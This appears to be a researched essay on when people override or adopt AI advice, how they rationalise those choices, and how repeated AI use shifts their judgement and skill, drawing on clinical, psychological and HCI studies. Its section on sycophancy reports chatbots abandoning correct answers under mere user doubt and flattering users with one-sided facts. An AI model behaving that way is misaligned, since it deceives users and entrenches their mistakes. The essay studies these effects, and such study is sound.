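| Did the physician think any source supported CORA? | Only CORA right | Only physician right | Physician right in the end |
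|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 121 | 23 | 101 of 144 |
| No | 50 | 25 | 40 of 75 |
| Total | 171 | 48 | 141 of 219 |

If the physicians had always taken CORA's answer in these 219 cases, they would have been right in 171 instead of 141. They overrode its errors about 1.8 times as often as its correct answers, but to do better than copying it, they needed to override errors more than about 3.6 times as often (171 divided by 48). The published counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians after they saw its answers.

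Whether the sources seemed to support CORA's answer strongly predicted whether physicians overrode it. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Unsupportive sources were a sensible reason to doubt CORA, but even then it was right twice as often as the physician, so physicians needed to look further before overriding it.

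CORA may have had an advantage on these questions because they came from public collections that its underlying model could have seen in training. The physicians also judged the sources themselves. Chanda and colleagues told them to do so whether or not they believed the answer, but someone who doubts an answer may still find its sources less convincing.

Evidence from real patients is more limited. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an AI built into the medical records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and more than half of these recommendations (67) appeared in the final notes. In another 118 records, clinicians removed a risk that had been in the first version of their notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the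 records, although the AI's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines. Some of those notes may have needed no change.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial. General cardiologists who used AMIE, a medical language model from Google, reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists caught most such errors, and the assessments they produced with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% leaves out any made-up content the cardiologists missed. They could compare AMIE's claims with the patient's test results, which made invented findings easier to spot.

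### Changing the advice instead of rejecting it

People sometimes override advice by adjusting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with an AI that was not a language model and had a known weakness. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations did better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but worse in complex cases than in other cases.

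In one study, 228 critical-care physicians each chose a combination of fluid treatment and drugs that raise blood pressure for up to six complex cases. A panel of five experts had already rated every option. Physicians working without the AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have given them an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. The improvement over working alone was not statistically significant, but the weak advice did them no obvious harm.

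Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than they would have alone, whether the recommendation was good or poor. When it was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as the same drugs with a different amount of fluid. These nearby treatments were optimal far more often than ones further away. A simple count of overrides would include these nearby choices, even if the physician had started from the AI's plan.

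Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case, but there is little direct evidence of this, since only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate a case. The nearby treatments may also have been good because the AI's poor recommendations were often near misses. The same approach would help less with an AI whose errors were larger.

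Less prescriptive advice did not lead to better decisions than a single recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose optimally 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid.

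### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

One reason people override good advice is that they have seen the adviser fail. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion. Participants in their experiments could stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, in one task about how well MBA students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

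In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described an opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimates. They moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from other people.

The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes and were mostly comparing it with other people. Their preference for it weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. People may therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still override it when they have a view of their own or have seen it make mistakes.

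Whether people override an algorithm may also depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predicting future outcomes, such as sales or students' grades, where even the best forecast will often be wrong. Studies that find too much reliance on automation have mostly involved diagnosis, where there is a right answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people are less averse to an algorithm if they have some control over its output.

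One mistake is usually a poor reason to override an AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. A person who is right 80% of the time has an 89% chance, but may never find out about her own mistakes. But if the mistake reveals a weakness, as when the chatbot gives Ruth a weekday time on a public holiday, she has good reason to doubt its other holiday times, and much less reason to doubt its times for ordinary weekdays.

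### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If people usually knew when to override an AI, a person with an AI should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

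When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but people who had the AI's advice reached only 69%. In an experiment with the same design on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

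Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible reason is that people are attached to their own first answers, which makes them miss more right answers when the AI is more accurate than they are.

The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). Tasks such as writing or making images showed an average gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could have been chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Almost all of these experiments left the final decision to the person, and most took place before chatbots were widely used.

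A rule can assign each case to the person or the AI, instead of leaving each override to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). GPT-5-mini and groups of online participants separately answered questions on subjects ranging from science to deception, and both reported their confidence. The rules used the AI's answer if the AI was confident enough and the group's majority answer otherwise. Some rules also used the group's confidence.

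On 952 test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9% and the human majority 50%. The best rule for when to override the AI scored 69.3%, but the study was much too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from no gain. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have scored about 78%. The rules tested found few of those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

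Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. They had mostly learned to adopt the AI's right answers and had not become reliably better at overriding its wrong ones.

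The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model available. Specialists might have been right more often when the model was wrong. People and the AI also seemed to have different strengths that a better rule could use. In one set of conversations with hidden motives, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

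### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for screening job applicants. Developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

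These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions the danger of relying on AI too much but not the danger of rejecting good advice. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study could already overrule the hiring test, and those who made more overrides hired people who left sooner. To find out whether overrides are helping, an employer would also have to record them and compare the results with the system's recommendations.

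## Reasons given after the decision

Employers who record overrides usually want to know the reasons too. But a reason can be true and sensible without having influenced the decision. Ruth told her teacher that she had ignored the chatbot's answer of 5 because chatbots are bad at word problems. She may have been right about chatbots, but she had rejected the answer before that thought occurred to her.

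A reason produced a decision if the person would probably have decided differently without it. Suppose Ruth rejects a chatbot's answer of 100 because her one-machine check gives 5. She would have accepted the answer if the check had given 100, so the check produced her decision. Her remark about word problems did not, because she would still have rejected 100 even if she had thought chatbots were excellent at word problems.

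The test depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which Ruth can't observe. She remembers her answer and perhaps the chatbot's, and has to work out the rest.

### Plausible explanations

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people explain their own decisions much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

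In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

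Some of those explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected word anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the prompt. The other half gave similar explanations, so a student's explanation doesn't show whether that student needed the prompt.

The clearest support for Nisbett and Wilson's theory comes from a study in which 152 students read an extract from a novel about a baby who drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than those predictions.

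*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research in *Telling More Than We Can Know* is selective, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the researchers expected. Nisbett and Wilson themselves concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. They accept that people usually name the real cause when it is noticeable and plausible, so Ruth would probably report her one-machine check correctly.

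Ruth could more easily be wrong about why she dislikes an answer. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly but had the same accent and appearance in both versions. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less, but his coldness had made them find the accent irritating. Similarly, Ruth might dislike a chatbot's answer, find its explanation clumsy as a result, and sincerely say that she rejected the answer because of the explanation.

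### Explaining a choice they didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when an individual gives reasons that could not have produced their choice. In the study, 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

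Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Counting the swaps they mentioned only later, they detected no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the faces were less similar. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps immediately.

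People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones, according to three raters who didn't know which were which. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Many, such as calling the face nice, were too general to classify.

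People may have no precise reasons for finding one face more attractive than another. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got a similar result with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling the other, which had been secretly swapped in. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But these choices were still matters of taste, whereas someone who had worked out 5 in the widget puzzle could notice that 100 didn't match her working.

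Choice blindness resembles adopt-then-rationalise more than override-then-rationalise, because participants were defending an outcome that someone else had produced. But they didn't know this, whereas Ruth saw the chatbot give the answer. To think of it as her own, she has to forget or stop thinking about where it came from.

### When people want a particular answer

A reason that comes before the decision can also be suspect. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for beliefs that support it, without realising that the search is one-sided. They accept the conclusion only if they can justify it in a way that might persuade a neutral observer, and this maintains what earlier research called an "illusion of objectivity".

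In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. Since men presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine, this suggests that the women who consumed a lot doubted the article because it threatened them.

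Under the test above, a reason found this way can still have produced the decision. If a heavy coffee drinker had found nothing wrong with the article, she might have accepted it. Kunda describes an experiment on capital punishment in which people accepted the conclusion of a study they disagreed with until the researchers gave them a list of criticisms. In override-then-rationalise, the person rejects the answer whether or not they find a reason. Real cases may fall in between, as when Ruth rejects an answer, looks for a reason, and then accepts the answer because she can't think of one.

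### The reasons clinicians record

Prescribing software provides a large record of the reasons people give for overriding a computer. It warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, and many systems ask them to explain why they dismiss a warning. These systems follow fixed rules and are not language models.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where clinicians had to select a reason before they could override a serious warning. They took the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often and examined eight overrides by each, 496 in total. Reviewers judged 338 of them (68%) appropriate, then checked the medical records to see whether the clinicians had done what they said or whether the notes supported their reason.

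| Recorded reason | Overrides | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 appropriate; clinicians did the monitoring in 43 of these |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 appropriate; clinicians followed through in 21 of these |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time had passed to support this in 63 |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A possible reason in the notes in 70 |

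Only about a third of the clinicians' promises to monitor led to any monitoring, even when the override was appropriate. Some clinicians may have forgotten to order the test, and others may have picked that reason only because they had to pick one. The records don't show which happened, but in both cases a risky prescription went ahead without the monitoring that was meant to justify it.

Clinicians who said the patient had already tolerated the drugs were more often right. According to the paper's abstract, there was no evidence to confirm this reason in 78 cases, but the paper's results support it in 63 of them.

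The reviewers found a possible reason for 70 of 80 unexplained overrides, most often that the patient had previously been prescribed both drugs. A sensible reason was therefore available in those cases, but the clinician may not have thought of it. The reviewers were, in effect, looking for a plausible cause of someone else's decision, and Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own decisions in the same way.

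The recorded reason also seems to have influenced whether reviewers judged an override appropriate. They approved 156 of the 302 overrides (52%) where the clinician's reason was a promise to monitor or adjust the dose, but 182 of the other 194 (94%). For some of the other reasons, such as "already tolerated", the procedure was to send the case on for a review of the records, which may explain the difference. The overall approval rate of 68% is therefore not fully independent of the reasons clinicians gave, and it comes from the people who overrode most.

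Some recorded reasons don't explain anything. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates the decision. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

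Not asking for reasons could also make some overrides hard to judge. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* evaluated a system that did not ask for them, and its reviewers, expecting this problem, added a "nondecidable" category.

### Radiologists and AI results without reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to assess bone age. Unlike the drug warnings, which told clinicians what the danger was, these tools gave results without explaining them. In all three departments, the results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement, which made the radiologists less certain.

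Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly combined the AI's results with their own judgement. They compared the AI's finding with what they knew and tried to reconcile the two, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". This took considerable effort, and the radiologists were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

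A radiologist who rejects an AI result that comes without an explanation has to supply the whole reason herself. If she rechecks the scan and finds that what the AI marked as a tumour is a blood vessel, her reason is specific to that scan. If she has only noticed that the AI disagrees with her, she can still say that these tools raise too many false alarms, but she could say that about any result she wanted to dismiss. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists worked with the tools but did not test which of the radiologists' reasons had produced their decisions.

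To show that people override a chatbot's answer and then rationalise the decision, researchers would have to record when someone rejects the answer, what they are thinking then, and how they explain it later. No published experiment on language models seems to do all of this, so nobody knows how common the pattern is. Chanda and colleagues' study comes fairly close, because physicians judged an AI's sources before giving their final answers, but they had already seen the AI's answer.

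Language models could make it more or less common for people to give reasons after they have decided. The models usually explain their answers, so a user has something specific to check. But someone who has already rejected an answer can find more to fault in a long explanation.

### Presenting the AI's reasons as one's own

In adopt-then-rationalise, the person may repeat a reason from the AI instead of inventing one. A chatbot that gives Ruth the wrong answer of 100 can also give the reason that more widgets need more time, and she can pass this on to her teacher. Shaw and Nave suggest that people who surrender to AI "may also come to believe that AI reasoning is their own". The researchers didn't test this by asking participants where their reasoning had come from.

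Tim Zindulka, Daniel Buschek and colleagues tested how well people remember where ideas came from in *The AI Memory Gap*, a 2025 preprint. They had 184 people come up with and develop ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate about work that had involved AI, and least accurate when they had developed the chatbot's idea or the chatbot had developed theirs. If people make the same mistakes with reasons, someone who adds a sentence of her own to a chatbot's explanation may be especially likely to misremember who wrote which part.

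Other people remember the source of their reasoning but don't disclose it. In experiments published in 2024, Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people often felt no authorship of AI-generated text but still did not name the AI as its author. Ruth's teacher can't tell from a confident explanation whether Ruth believes the reasoning is hers or is hiding where she got it.

Borrowing a reason isn't always rationalising. Suppose the chatbot answers 5 and explains that each machine takes five minutes to make one widget. Ruth sees that the explanation is right and changes her answer. She changed it because of the explanation, so she can honestly give that as her reason. She should still say that she got it from the chatbot if her teacher wants to know what she can do alone.

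The teacher can test whether Ruth understands the reason by asking how long 50 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is ten minutes, because each machine has to make two. Someone who has only memorised the chatbot's sentence may not work this out. But a correct answer shows only that Ruth understands the puzzle now, since she may have copied the 5 first and understood the reason later.

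### How sycophantic chatbots supply reasons

A chatbot can also help someone justify rejecting its answer after they have done so. Suppose a chatbot gives Ruth the correct answer, 5, and she types, "That can't be right." A sycophantic chatbot apologises and changes its answer to 100. Ruth can now tell her teacher that even the chatbot agreed with her, although she gave no argument and had made up her mind before it changed its answer.

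In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that several AI assistants, all now old, often abandoned correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. By contrast, GPT-4 kept defending its recommendations when the consultants questioned them.

A sycophantic chatbot may also provide reasons for what the user already wants to believe. According to Kunda, people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable. The participants in the capital punishment experiment accepted an unwelcome study until someone gave them criticisms of it. A chatbot can write such criticisms in seconds. If Ruth asks why chatbots are bad at word problems, without asking whether they are, she may get a list of reasons she could not have produced herself.

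*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The effect on certainty came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. People also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. This fits Kunda's account well, because favourable facts from a seemingly neutral source help people feel objective.

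In their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments on personal conflicts with a total of 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better and trusted the AI more.

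Both preprints suggest that an agreeable chatbot can make people surer of a position they already hold, without their noticing that it favors their view. Neither shows people explaining why they adopted or rejected an AI answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not flatter users or change their position just to agree. It also says the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise asks for honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and warns against flattery. These documents state goals, and models don't always meet them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' study show why such feedback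 can mislead a developer.

### The case for rationalising

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. People act partly from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain good information even though nobody reasoned their way to it. For example, an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. The infant may then adopt that belief to make sense of pulling back. The belief was not the real reason, but it is true and will help with later decisions.

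Cushman doesn't claim that this always works. He concedes that if all actions came from either sound reasoning or plain error, rationalising would only spread the errors. He gives the example of someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake. If that person then decided that the cookies must be in the living room, they would form a false belief to explain their mistake.

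His defence therefore depends on where a decision came from. An experienced radiologist may reject an AI's result because the scan looks wrong to her, and only then ask herself what would justify rejecting it. If years of feedback have trained her eye, she may find a faint shadow that she can describe and look for next time.

When Ruth rejects the 5, her intuition is the wrong answer the puzzle was designed to prompt. The reason she invents for rejecting it could do more damage than the original mistake. Suppose she can solve half of her word problems alone and the chatbot can solve 90%. If she comes to believe that chatbots are bad at word problems and stops using them, she will get about 40 more problems wrong in every 100. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) makes this kind of objection, arguing that rationalising puts mistakes into the mental map people need for planning.

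Cushman discusses people's own actions, but his argument could extend to answers they adopt from a reliable AI. If Ruth copies the AI's correct answer of 5 and then tries to work out why it is right, she may discover how the puzzle works. Or she may decide that the answer is 5 because the question mentions five machines and five widgets. That explanation fits this answer but will fail on the next puzzle. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct reason, so she needs to test her reason on another case.

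*Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) argues that acting first and then making up beliefs and desires isn't the typical form of rationalisation, and that Cushman's account obscures some of the harms of rationalisation. One harm arises when other people rely on the explanation. Ruth's invented reason might help her think, but her teacher asked what had made her ignore the chatbot and got a false answer.

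### Telling the two kinds of reason apart

The simplest precaution is to write down the reasons for a decision before making it. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. A form that asks clinicians for a reason when they are already dismissing a warning may therefore come too late to improve the decision.

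Before opening the chat, Ruth could write that she will accept any answer that fits one machine making one widget in five minutes. If she then rejects the 5, her note shows that she didn't use the criterion she had chosen. If she writes the note after seeing the 5 but before entering her answer, it is less useful, because she may already have decided to reject the 5. Expecting to justify a judgement can also make the judgement worse. Kunda cites a study in which this expectation made people give more weight to irrelevant information.

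Another approach is to ask what would have changed the decision. A radiologist who says she rejected a result because the supposed tumour was a blood vessel should be able to say that she would have accepted it if it hadn't been one. If she can't think of anything that would have changed her mind, the reason she gave probably didn't determine her decision. But her answer is also a report about her own thinking, and the students who had never read about the messy crib were confidently wrong about how it would have affected them. Changing the case and observing what people decide is safer. A researcher could show clinicians the same drug warning for two patients, only one of whom has already taken both drugs safely. If the clinicians override the warning equally often for both patients, the one patient's safe use of the drugs can't be the reason.

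When such an experiment isn't possible, comparing many similar decisions may show the same thing. Suppose Ruth says she overrides a chatbot because it is bad at word problems. For each of 80 questions, she records what she expected the chatbot to answer.

| Type of question | Overrides when she expected the answer | Overrides when the answer surprised her |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
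| Other questions | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In these made-up figures, she overrides the chatbot no more often on word problems than on anything else. Her overrides depend instead on whether the answer surprises her. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position on stocking buyers in the same way, by comparing the buyers' choices, even though each buyer could readily explain their own.

The comparison can't establish the reason for any single decision. Ruth may have spotted a real mistake in one of the 12 surprising word problems, just as some students would have named Tide without any prompt. She would need a note written at the time to show that she had.

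## What repeated use does to a person's own judgement

Ruth's record of 80 questions depends on what she expected the chatbot to answer, and these expectations may change the longer she uses it. If the chatbot correctly solves 30 puzzles like the one about widgets, she may start to think of the right answer before the tempting one. The tempting answer may feel even more obvious to her if the chatbot keeps giving it.

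Shaw and Nave include this effect among their hybrid routes as "long-run reanchoring of intuition". It is the slowest route, because an AI answer today affects a person's first answer to a later question. Their experiments couldn't test it, because each lasted a single session and the chatbot's wrong answers were already the intuitive ones.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants judged whether images of tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, showed an invented disease. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones (for half the participants, the colours were reversed). A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark cells as positive.

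In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. In another, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how often participants in both experiments misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
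|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone (60 + 25 samples) | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout (60 + 25 samples) | 6% | 5% |
| AI first, then alone (40 + 40 samples) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI (40 + 40 samples) | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it, although they made few errors on other samples. Practising alone first did not visibly protect people from the AI's mistake once they started using it. In the experiment with two orders, about 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

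Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. Results for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, favour the second explanation. Neither answer is right for these samples, so carelessness alone wouldn't push people towards one, but someone who had learned that 40% dark cells are enough would call them positive. People who had used the AI called them positive 58% of the time in the first of these experiments and 74% in the second, compared with 43% and 53% for those who had not.

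Vicente and Matute tested people on the unaided samples straight after the aided ones, in the same session, although they write of an influence "in the long run". *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later paper on the same effect, cites a case from medical practice in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues, who described the case, believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the AI's criteria.

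### First answers that drift

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tracked a change in people's judgement as it happened. They showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified the sets as more sad 65% of the time.

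The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help to predict an answer, always giving the more common one is the best strategy.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of 50 sets and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they couldn't have been copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift, but those answers were also less biased.

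When participants believed that the network's answers came from a person, their first answers drifted less, from 51% to 55%. The drift therefore seems to depend on where participants think the answers come from, as well as on the size of the bias.

Repeated use can also improve judgement. In a second experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from three algorithms in turn. After working with one that was always correct, their own estimates were off by 13.5 points on average, compared with 15.0 before. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pushed their estimates up by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally by the study's measures. People may therefore not notice when a biased AI changes their judgement.

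In these two experiments, people's first answers drifted while they were still using the AI. In a third, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. Most of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards, with no similar rise among people who had looked at abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long such effects last.

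### A changed intuition or a lost skill

When a person's intuition shifts, their first answers change to resemble the AI's. These answers may be better or worse than before, depending on the AI. A person who has lost a skill makes more mistakes of all kinds, including ones the AI would never make.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to estimate how many sweets are in various jars, and it usually guesses too high. If her own guesses become too high as well, her intuition has shifted. If she lets the chatbot do all her long multiplication and becomes slow and error-prone at it, she has lost a skill, even if the chatbot never made a mistake.

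Someone can also do worse without AI because they have stopped paying attention. That may look like a lost skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

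The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, though doctors found few of these in either period.

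The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed around the same time could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, about 74% more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, when they do much of the looking.

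With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that it would lead randomised trials to overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors working without AI in those trials might also have become worse.

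The fall was also uneven. The detection rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell most at centres that started with high ones, as we would expect if some of those centres had an unusually good first period.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a polyp, so reduced attention seems more likely. The study also can't show a shift in intuition, because it doesn't report whether the doctors missed the same kinds of polyp as the AI.

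### Programmers learning a new library

Someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

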